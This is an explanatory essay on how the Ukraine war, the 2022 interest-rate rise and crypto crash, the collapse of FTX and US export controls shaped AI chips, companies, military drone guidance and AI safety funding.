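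Some chipmakers had already found other neon suppliers after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 drove up prices. DeCarlo and Goodman report that prices rose by more than 600%, whereas SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* gives the increase as 60%. Ukraine's export records support a figure much closer to the higher one. The average value of its rare gas exports rose from $51 per cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015, and the peak was higher than the yearly average. As chipmakers changed suppliers and China added a lot of capacity, Ukraine's share of the world market fell from about 70% to 50%. By 2022, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the chip-printing machines, was buying only about 20% of its neon from the region.

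American chipmakers had diversified much less and still got nearly all their chip-grade neon from Ukraine. They benefited indirectly from the new capacity elsewhere. Laser makers also helped by changing software and operating methods, which cut neon use by 25% to 70%, and the chip surplus that began later in 2022 further reduced demand for neon. In South Korea the price of neon fell from 30 million won to 5 million, still more than three times what it had been before the spike.

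### Sanctions on Russian AI

In February 2022 the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including many foreign chips made with American equipment or software. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan soon imposed their own bans. Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying Russia almost immediately, according to RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that from June 2022 Taiwanese companies could not export to Russia any chip that ran faster than 25 megahertz, had more than 144 pins or processed 32 or more bits at a time. The 32-bit limit would have barred even Intel's 386 processor, released in 1985.

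A *Wall Street Journal* analysis of United Nations trade data, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that this omits some shipments through third countries, so the true fall was probably smaller. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that in December 2025 a Russian manufacturer, Delta Computers, advertised a server that could hold up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which are illegal to export to Russia.

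The known smuggling is small by the standards of the leading AI companies. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. At about $30,000 each, that would pay for roughly 4,000 H100s, or fewer after smugglers' markups, while a single American data centre had 100,000 by late 2024. Supplies may also be getting harder to find. *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, reports a sharp fall in deliveries of GPU servers through "parallel imports", which enter the country without the manufacturer's consent.

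Russian companies are nevertheless using more AI. They used about six times as much cloud GPU computing in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. The card they used most was Nvidia's A4000, released in 2021 for office workstations, which can run a trained model of modest size but is poorly suited to training a large one. This helps to explain why Russian companies now build products on freely downloadable Chinese models, a pattern that The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes. In May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development, said it was also looking for Chinese chips.

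It is uncertain how good Russian AI would have been without the war. An expert with close ties to Sberbank's AI team told RFE/RL that Russia had had a chance to become a world leader in image generation. That is plausible for early 2022, when such models were still fairly cheap to train. But the cost of leading models then rose so fast that most countries fell behind, including many that could buy all the chips they wanted. President Putin named a shortage of electricity as another obstacle in November 2026, according to Хартия'97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), and Ukrainian drones had hit data centres belonging to Sberbank and Yandex the month before. The sanctions probably turned a moderate lag into a large one. They had little effect on the world's stock of computing power, since Nvidia could easily sell the same chips elsewhere.

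### The programmers who left

In March 2022, within a month of the invasion, an industry group called the Russian Association of Electronic Communications estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 technical workers had left because sanctions had cut off technology they needed for their jobs, according to Fortune (2022). More men fled in September, when Russia began calling up reservists. That December, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce. He said 80% of them still worked for Russian companies.

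Officials had reasons to understate the numbers, but independent evidence suggests a similar share. In *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs compared the locations that active software developers listed on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in February 2021 and November 2022. Of those who had been in Russia, 11.1% now listed another country, compared with 2.8% in nearby countries not directly involved in the war. The difference of about 8 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the war's effect, though it may be too low because another 13.2% of the Russian developers had hidden their location.

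Wachs estimated that arrivals from Russia increased the number of developers by 42% in Armenia, 60% in Cyprus and 94% in Georgia. Other developers went to Turkey, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Those who left had been more active and had more collaborators than those who stayed. Neither the minister nor Wachs counted AI researchers separately, so the effect on Russian AI could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

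### From Yandex to Nebius

Yandex ran Russia's main search engine and was one of Nvidia's largest customers outside the United States and China. Shares in its Dutch parent company traded on Nasdaq, which suspended them when Russia invaded. The European Union sanctioned Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, in 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2024, after he had publicly condemned the invasion.

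By then the parent company was selling everything it owned in Russia. The Kremlin required foreign sellers to accept a discount of at least 50%, and negotiations took about two years. The sale closed in July 2024 for around $5.4 billion, paid as $2.8 billion in cash and the rest in the seller's own shares, according to Marrow's *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 bln deal*. The Russian buyers got more than 95% of Yandex's revenue, assets and employees, according to Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*.

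The Dutch company kept 1,300 employees and four businesses, in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and education. It renamed itself Nebius, with Volozh as chief executive, and began renting out Nvidia GPUs for AI. The table lists its five-year contracts with Microsoft and Meta, using figures from SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft turns to Nebius in nearly $20B AI infrastructure deal* (2025) and The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026).

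| Customer | Announced | Initial or dedicated capacity | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2025 | $17.4 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Meta | November 2025 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Meta | March 2026 | $12 billion | $27 billion |
| Total | | $32.4 billion | $49.4 billion |

The last contract has a wide range because Meta agreed to take up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius cannot sell to anyone else. Data centre builders can also use such a promise as security for loans. Nebius planned to borrow against its Microsoft contract to help pay for the chips and buildings that Microsoft needed. Nvidia, which sells Nebius its chips, invested $2 billion in the company in March 2026.

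Nebius had revenue of $981 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. It still has to build most of what it has sold, and Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reports that some of its data centres are late.

Without the war, Nebius would almost certainly not exist in this form. But Microsoft and Meta would still have wanted the computing power, and they were signing similar contracts with Nebius's competitors. The break-up of Yandex left Nebius, a Dutch company, with $2.8 billion in cash, experienced engineers and a long-standing relationship with Nvidia just as demand for AI computing was rising rapidly. The break-up therefore affected who built some data centres, and perhaps where, much more than the total number built.

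### Jamming and drone guidance

Ukraine and Russia both use large numbers of small attack drones. A typical one sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming is most effective close to the target, because the jammer is often there and a low-flying drone gets only a weak signal from its distant pilot. The pilot may lose control in the last few hundred metres and miss.

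Software can steer a drone over the final stretch to its target without a radio link. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the connection still works, and a small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new frame of video and steers towards it. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would use fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. These are estimates from the field, not results from a controlled trial, and the hit rates probably vary a great deal with the weather, the target and the jamming.

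Katja Bego's Chatham House study, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the...* (2026), cautions against overstating this autonomy, since AI in drones mostly helps pilots to lock on to targets and get past jamming. Since 2024 both armies have also used a simpler way around jamming, flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre many kilometres long, which carries the pilot's signals and cannot be jammed. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so demand for AI guidance remains.

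The software has to learn what its targets look like, and peacetime photographs seldom show a tank under netting, in smoke or through a cheap camera. Ukraine has an unusually large supply of suitable video. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, combines video feeds from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews so that commanders can watch the battlefield, and it stores the footage. By late 2024 it had 2 million hours of video, or 228 years. People mark the vehicles, soldiers and weapons in selected frames, and a model trained on these examples learns to find them in new video.

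In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let its allies train AI models on its combat data. Ukraine hopes to get better weapons in return, and the allies get data they could not produce themselves. Bego cites reports that Ukrainian drones and AI systems routinely outperform those of Western companies, many of which are using the war to test their products. Without the war, armies would still have worked on autonomous drones, as they had for decades, but they would not have had millions of hours of video from a battlefield full of jammers.

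### Europe's defence investment

The war also increased funding for military AI, especially in Europe. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the amount a decade earlier. The European Defence Agency's figure for 2021 was €214 billion, so most of the increase came after the invasion, though inflation accounts for part of it. A small but growing share of the spending goes to AI.

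Private investors followed the public money. Bego reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. In the EU, venture-backed investment in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, rose by about 80% in a year. Five European defence-technology funds opened in 2025, bringing the total to 13. Many banks and pension funds had avoided weapons companies or had rules against investing in them, and governments are now relaxing some of those rules. Two of Europe's most valuable young technology companies, Helsing of Germany and Tekever of Portugal, now work mainly on military AI.

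American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of Europe's NATO members. European start-ups also find it hard to raise the large sums they need once they have a working product.

Bego calls the invasion a major factor in this boom but doesn't estimate how much of it would have happened without the war. The timing suggests that other causes mattered too. Private investment grew fastest in 2025, three years into the war, after President Trump's return to office had made European governments doubt that America would defend them. AI companies of every kind were also raising more money that year. A good test would compare defence start-ups with similar AI start-ups that had no military customers. But doubts about American protection would have seemed much less urgent if Russia had not been fighting a large war in Europe, so the invasion probably explains more of the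 boom than the timing suggests.

### OpenAI and Google change their rules

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, but still forbade customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Google went further in February 2025, dropping a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made that promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video.

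The war was probably not the main cause of these changes. They came well after February 2022, and neither company mentioned Ukraine in explaining them. OpenAI said the old wording ruled out uses it wanted to support, and mentioned its work with the Pentagon on cybersecurity. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced Google's new principles, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Their argument fits rivalry with China much better than the war in Ukraine.

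Washington's efforts to recruit Silicon Valley also began before the invasion. The Pentagon opened an office there under President Obama, largely because it feared that China was making better use of its own technology companies. Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Google was already pursuing a major Pentagon cloud contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it won a share of one worth up to $9 billion.

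The prospect of direct sales explains Google's change better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's first big Pentagon contract, in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million, when the company's yearly revenue was about $13 billion. OpenAI had more to gain from the government's goodwill than from sales, since it also wanted help with electricity, data-centre permits and export rules.

The war probably made these decisions easier. It showed that commercial technology could help a smaller country resist an invasion, which made military work more respectable among engineers and investors. It also influenced what the companies did after loosening their rules. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones, which the war had shown to be a serious threat. But American companies would very probably have loosened their rules within a few years anyway. Rivalry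 with China and the hope of government business explain the change better than the war does.

### A needed defence or a lower barrier

Supporters of military AI argue that democracies cannot protect themselves without it. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American software company Palantir, describes its mission as defending the West, and the company argues in its 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley owes a moral debt to the country where it prospered. Torsten Reil, a co-founder of Helsing, says that if Europe builds its own systems, it can decide how much autonomy to accept. Ukraine has a more immediate need, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and cannot stop Russia from developing the same weapons.

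Critics fear that each step makes the next one easier. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, said Google's change showed why voluntary promises cannot replace law. Bego, who also sees economic opportunities in military AI, warns that governments and companies that depend on each other may feel pressure to remove safeguards and deploy harmful systems too quickly.

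Jamming may determine whether people continue to choose drones' targets. If it begins 500 metres from a tank, the pilot can usually see and mark the tank before the signal fails. But if it begins 10 kilometres away, the pilot loses contact before there is a target to mark, and the drone is useless unless its software can pick one by itself. Drones with target lock already have the camera and computer for this, and Ukraine's footage can supply the training data, so the technical barrier is low. It would stay low whatever rules OpenAI and Google adopt, because the software is small and cheap and mostly comes from other companies.

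Supporters of a treaty have struggled to turn this concern into binding rules. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the resolution did not oblige anyone to stop building these weapons.

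## The 2022 rise in interest rates and the crypto crash

American prices were rising quickly even before Russia invaded Ukraine, because households were spending their pandemic savings and factories and ports could not keep up. The war pushed prices higher, and inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The Federal Reserve, which had held its main interest rate near zero for two years, raised it by 5.25 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. Technology companies laid off hundreds of thousands of people, and venture capital shrank. Cryptocurrencies crashed, which exposed a fraud at one of the largest funders of AI safety research. AI companies later took over some of the sites where crypto businesses had used large amounts of electricity.

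### How dearer money reaches research

*Monetary Policy and Innovation* (Ma and Zimmermann, 2023) describes two ways higher rates discourage research. Customers buy less when borrowing is expensive, so a new product earns less and a company has less reason to develop it. Investors also become less willing to take risks, which matters most to start-ups that have nothing to sell yet.

The effect is hard to measure because central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, and companies also spend more on research in good times. Ma and Zimmermann therefore used only the part of each rate change that economic conditions at the time do not explain, from a series covering 1969 to 2007. For each outcome *x*, such as the logarithm of venture capital investment, they estimated:

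*x*(*t* + *h*) = *α* + *β* × shock(*t*) + *γ* × controls(*t*) + error

Here *β* is the change in the outcome *h* quarters after an unexpected rise of one percentage point. The controls include recent values of the outcome, interest rates, output, prices and unemployment. Repeating the estimate for each value of *h* traces the effect over several years.

| Outcome | Largest fall after a one-point rise | Timing |
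|---|---|---|
| Investment in research, software and similar assets | about 1% | within 2 years |
| Research spending by listed companies | about 3% | 2 to 3 years |
| Venture capital | up to 25% | 1 to 3 years |
| Patent filings in important technologies | up to 9% | 3 to 4 years |

The venture capital estimate is imprecise because the historical data are noisy. Still, funding fell even for early-stage start-ups, whose products were years from sale, so weak demand was probably not the only cause. Large listed companies also filed fewer patents, although most had enough money to continue, which suggests that demand mattered too.

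A study of Norwegian companies, *Monetary transmission to firm-level R&D*, found that a one-point rise in interest rates reduced their own research spending by about 0.5% of value added, mainly through wages. For a company that spends 5% of its value added on research, that would be a cut of a tenth.

These estimates cannot be scaled up to fit 2022. If venture capital fell by 25% for each percentage point, compounded over 5.25 points, it would lose nearly four-fifths of its value. It fell by about 30% a year from 2022, after growing by 20% a year from 2012 to 2021, according to Ma and Zimmermann. Two years of 30% falls would halve it. Most of the 2022 increase in interest rates was a response to inflation rather than a surprise of the kind they studied, and investors had been overpaying for start-ups in 2021. Research spending in the economy as a whole kept growing.

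### Layoffs, and the exception for generative AI

Technology companies cut about 165,000 jobs in 2022 and 264,000 in 2023, according to the tracking site Layoffs.fyi. Higher rates were only part of the reason. Meta, which owns Facebook, had nearly doubled its workforce since 2019, and Mark Zuckerberg admitted that he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. Meta announced 21,000 job cuts in two rounds, but said it was moving resources towards AI.

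The cuts did reach some AI teams. Meta disbanded a group that had built a language model for proteins, and several of its members founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team soon after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and Microsoft eliminated a small AI ethics team in March 2023. Both companies evidently found ethics staff easier to do without than engineers. Interest rates explain little of Twitter's decision, however, because Musk's purchase had left the company with heavy debt and he wanted to change how it was run.

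Corporate investment in AI fell by 30% in 2022 as part of the general slump. AI funding diverged from the slump in January 2023, when Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs on the 18th and, five days later, a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Ma and Zimmermann found that venture investment had fallen in every major industry group and that the one exception in 2023 was generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures and other content), largely because of Microsoft's deal.

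The exception soon broadened. The AI Index later put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion for 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Without Microsoft's $10 billion, the total would still have grown almost fivefold. After ChatGPT, investors expected such rapid growth that interest rates a few percentage points higher made little difference. The hyperscalers also still paid for computing out of their earnings.

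Earlier technologies had grown in worse economic conditions. Electrification continued through the American banking panics of 1893 and 1907, and computing spread despite the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Ma and Zimmermann suggest that a bad economy may make such a wave of technology smaller without ending it. The slump did affect other AI companies in 2023, since total private investment in AI fell slightly.

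### FTX's money

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and secretly let Alameda use FTX customers' deposits. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

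FTX and Alameda made their largest AI investment in Anthropic, then a year-old laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees. They put in about $500 million, most of a $580 million funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022, and received roughly 8% of its shares.

The exchange's charitable arm opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award as they saw fit, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund's AI safety grants had reached about $32 million by August.

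Some of the Future Fund's largest grants went to organisations close to its staff. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, an adviser to wealthy donors. Longview's advisers included the fund's head, Nick Beckstead, and one of its advisers, the philosopher William MacAskill.

Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022. Rising interest rates contributed, though several crypto lenders also failed because of their own bad bets. In early November 2022, a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's assets consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Higher rates helped to expose the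 fraud, but he had begun it while rates were still low.

### Grants lost and reclaimed

The Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX failed, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", according to Fortune. Researchers who had planned around this money had little time to replace it. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that one doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave his programme.

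Those who had already received their grants could have to return the money, because the bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's property for the people it owes, can demand some past payments back. For gifts made with the proceeds of a fraud, federal law reaches back two years before the bankruptcy, which covers the Future Fund's whole existence. The 90-day limit that The Deep Dive mentions applies to payments that favour one creditor over others.

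The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions, had received $1.25 million earlier in 2022. It set the money aside within weeks and eventually returned it, minus legal and administrative costs. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), the decision was fairly easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap.

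Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid much more. Its British and American branches paid the estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to its announcement in *EV updates*. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported in October 2023 that the estate had also gone to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Many smaller recipients probably kept their grants. According to a court filing discussed in *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on an effective altruism forum, suing them would have cost more than it was worth.

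### The sale of the Anthropic stake

Anthropic did not have to return anything because, unlike a charity that receives a grant, it had given FTX shares in exchange, and the estate could recover value by selling them.

The estate sold the stake in two parts in 2024, both at about $30 a share. In March it agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC, an Abu Dhabi investment company, paid $500 million for 16.6 million of them. The trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million for $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million a little over two months later. According to Bitcoinist, the largest buyer was the venture capital fund G Squared, which bought 4.5 million shares for about $135 million.

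The total of about $1.34 billion was nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and about a tenth of the $12.7 billion that a court in August 2024 ordered FTX and Alameda to pay. Most creditors were due to receive more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, mainly because cryptocurrencies had recovered, according to Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024). Many would still have done better if they had kept their bitcoin.

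In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Later share issues would have diluted the estate's 8% stake, but even a 3% stake would have been worth about $29 billion, more than 20 times the sale price. The estate had no good way to foresee this when it sold, and its creditors had already waited more than a year for their money.

The crypto boom probably helped Anthropic train large models sooner, and the company kept FTX's investment after the crash. Without that investment, Anthropic would have raised about $200 million by the spring of 2022 instead of $700 million, and might have needed months to find other investors.

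### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

The other main funder of AI safety was also losing money. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Meta shares, which were only part of that fortune, fell 64% in 2022. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value that year.

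FTX's collapse brought Open Philanthropy many new applicants. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy suspended most new commitments in its "longtermist" programmes, which cover AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism movement. During the pause, which lasted less than two months, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and considered how many they could afford.

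In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023), then one of the organisation's two chief executives, explains how it set the budget. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a funder can spend about 8% of its initial capital each year for 20 years before the money runs out, or about 5.5% for 50 years. By dollar value, about 40% of past grants clearly met the new standard and another 30% met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that met it.

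Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist giving to stay flat or rise, rather than fall by 45%, because the organisation now had more good applicants to choose from. It was not short of cash even after its assets fell, since it could roughly double its spending before it was on course to use up the longtermist money within 20 years. The higher bar mostly affected weaker proposals. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants.

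The clearest immediate reduction was in global health. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, but gave $350 million. That was still $50 million more than the year before, and Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from about $400 million to over $650 million.

### How much safety funding disappeared

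*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 at about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million. Together, the three gave about $80 million. The share of funding lost depends on how much the Future Fund would have given in 2023.

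| If the Future Fund had continued in 2023 | AI safety grants | Share of the four funds' total |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount as from February to August 2022 | $32 million | 28% |
| $300 million for all causes, 15% of it for AI | $45 million | 36% |
| Same pace as from February to August 2022, for a full year | $64 million | 44% |

The middle estimate uses the AI share of the fund's grants up to June 2022. The $300 million is a round figure based on *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, which says the collapse cost the wider movement several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding.

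A loss of about a third is a reasonable central estimate, but it is relative to what people had expected. Even an honest FTX would have lost much of its value in the crypto crash and would probably have reduced its giving. Without FTX's failure, the surviving funders might also have given less to AI safety. The calculation also excludes safety research inside AI companies, which *An overview* estimates at $32 million a year.

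Recovery took roughly two to three years. *An overview* counts $111 million of AI safety funding in 2024, which is about the lowest estimate of what the four funds would have given in 2023. But the three surviving funds gave almost the same amount in 2024 as in 2023. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants rose to $64 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell to $13 million. The growth came from newer programmes, including $10 million each from OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation.

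A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that longtermist grants, adjusted for inflation, were still 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Grants missing from the public databases may explain some of the difference. Around the end of 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* described gaps that donors could still fill, but predicted that new funders would cover most of them within a couple of years.

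By 2025 the shortage of money was over. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists more than $500 million in funding, including about $400 million from Coefficient Giving. It defines AI safety more broadly than *An overview* does, which explains part of the increase from 2024, but even after any plausible correction the total would be at least as high as it might have been with the Future Fund.

The field nevertheless remained dependent on Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, which supplied 57% of the 2024 total and more than 70% of the 2025 total. The bulletin forecasts that its share will fall to about 56% in 2026, even as its AI safety grants reach $1 billion, because Longview and the new OpenAI Foundation are also growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, more than 50% above the year before.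 According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, and Moskovitz and Tuna had provided most of the $7 billion it had given since it began.

Having more donors does not necessarily make funding more secure, because much of the new money comes from people and foundations that own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, and argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on what AI companies are worth. In 2022, a fall in technology shares and a crypto crash hurt the two main funders at the same time. A fall in AI shares could hurt many more donors at once, and also push the companies to spend less on their own safety teams.

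### What happened to the mining machines

The crash also affected cryptocurrency miners, who earn new coins by running computers that compete to add transactions to a public record. Bitcoin miners' chips can do only one calculation, so they are useless for AI. Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used GPUs.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system in which people secure the network by pledging coins, leaving its miners without work. Their equipment had been making roughly 900 trillion guesses a second. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a good gaming card, could make about 100 million, so the idle equipment was equivalent to about 9 million of these cards.

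Few of the miners' graphics cards were any use for training large models. The RTX 3080 originally had 10 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so just storing them would have required 35 cards. The cards would also have had to exchange results constantly, and miners often connected each one by a single link hundreds of times slower than the connections between Nvidia's data-centre chips. Some owners used their cards to run small models or render films. Many cards went on sale second-hand, which made it harder for Nvidia to clear its surplus of gaming chips that year.

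CoreWeave had left mining before the switch. Three commodity traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum on GPUs. After an earlier crypto crash in 2018, they began renting out computing power, and they renamed the company in 2019. By 2022 it had customers in AI and film-making, experience running thousands of GPUs and a good relationship with Nvidia. Its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024.

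That growth came from new data-centre chips rather than old mining cards. In August 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion at roughly 14% interest, using its Nvidia chips as security. Few businesses could afford such a loan, but CoreWeave already had contracts with customers who needed the chips.

### Power and land

When AI companies began to run short of power, Bitcoin miners already had land, substations and permission to draw hundreds of megawatts, which were more useful than their mining machines. A large mine needs as much electricity as a town, and connecting a new site of that size to the grid can take years.

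| Asset | Use for AI |
|---|---|
| Grid connection and substation | High, because it can save years of waiting |
| Land and permits | High |
| Buildings | Limited, since many are simple sheds cooled by fans |
| Network links | Usually inadequate without new fibre |
| Bitcoin mining chips | None |

Converting a bitcoin mine for AI is closer to building a new data centre than to changing the computers in an old one. AI chips are packed much more densely than mining machines and often need liquid cooling. Bitcoin miners can switch off their machines when electricity is expensive, but cloud customers expect backup power. A mining shed typically costs less than $1 million per megawatt, and an AI data centre costs about ten times as much or more, excluding the chips.

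In November 2022, Iris Energy, an Australian company now called IREN, defaulted on loans for its mining machines. The lender had a claim on the machines but not on the sites, which Iris kept. In November 2025, Microsoft signed a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion to use AI chips at IREN's campus in Texas.

Another struggling miner, Argo Blockchain, sold its Helios site in Texas to Galaxy Digital for $65 million in December 2022. By August 2025 CoreWeave had agreed to lease all 800 megawatts of the site's approved power. Galaxy expected the leases to bring in an average of more than $1 billion a year over 15 years, though it first had to spend billions on construction.

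Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy that same month and emerged in January 2024. CoreWeave then agreed to pay around $10 billion over 12 years for about 590 megawatts at its sites. CoreWeave also tried to buy the company, offering about $1 billion in June 2024 and about $9 billion in shares a year later. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the second offer in October 2025 because they thought the company was worth more. In December Anthropic made a deal for 245 megawatts at a Louisiana site that Hut 8, a former miner, was developing. These leases run for 12 to 15 years, so they commit the sites to AI well beyond 2026.

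The crash made some sites cheap and changed who owned them, but it probably was not the main reason for converting them to AI. Miners were still signing AI leases when Bitcoin reached a record price of more than $120,000 in October 2025, because AI customers offered steadier income and usually more of it per megawatt. The boom before the crash mattered more, because miners had paid for grid connections several years before AI companies knew they would need them.

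## American export controls on chips for China

In May 2019 the United States added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. American officials accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran and feared that the Chinese government could use its equipment to spy. In 2020 they extended the licence requirement to foreign factories that used American tools or software to make Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. TSMC had been making Huawei's phone processors and its Ascend 910, an AI chip launched a year earlier.

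This was clearly an outside shock for Huawei's AI engineers, who lost their chip factory because of a dispute about telecoms. The controls of October 2022 were less clearly external, because BIS was responding partly to China's military use of AI. But a laboratory building chatbots in Hangzhou had done little to provoke the rules and could not have prevented them. BIS also gave little warning, putting the rules into force within two weeks and inviting comments afterwards.

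Later rounds of controls were less of a surprise. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the time BIS takes to draft rules can alert Chinese companies to stockpile. Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 also require Nvidia to let customers in China buy a year's supply of GPUs. The first round is therefore the best one for measuring the controls' effects.

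### What the rules measured

Governments can restrict chips more easily than other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and that very few companies can make them.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips; slow links make chips less useful for training large models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives this limit as 600 gigabytes a second in *BIS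 Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

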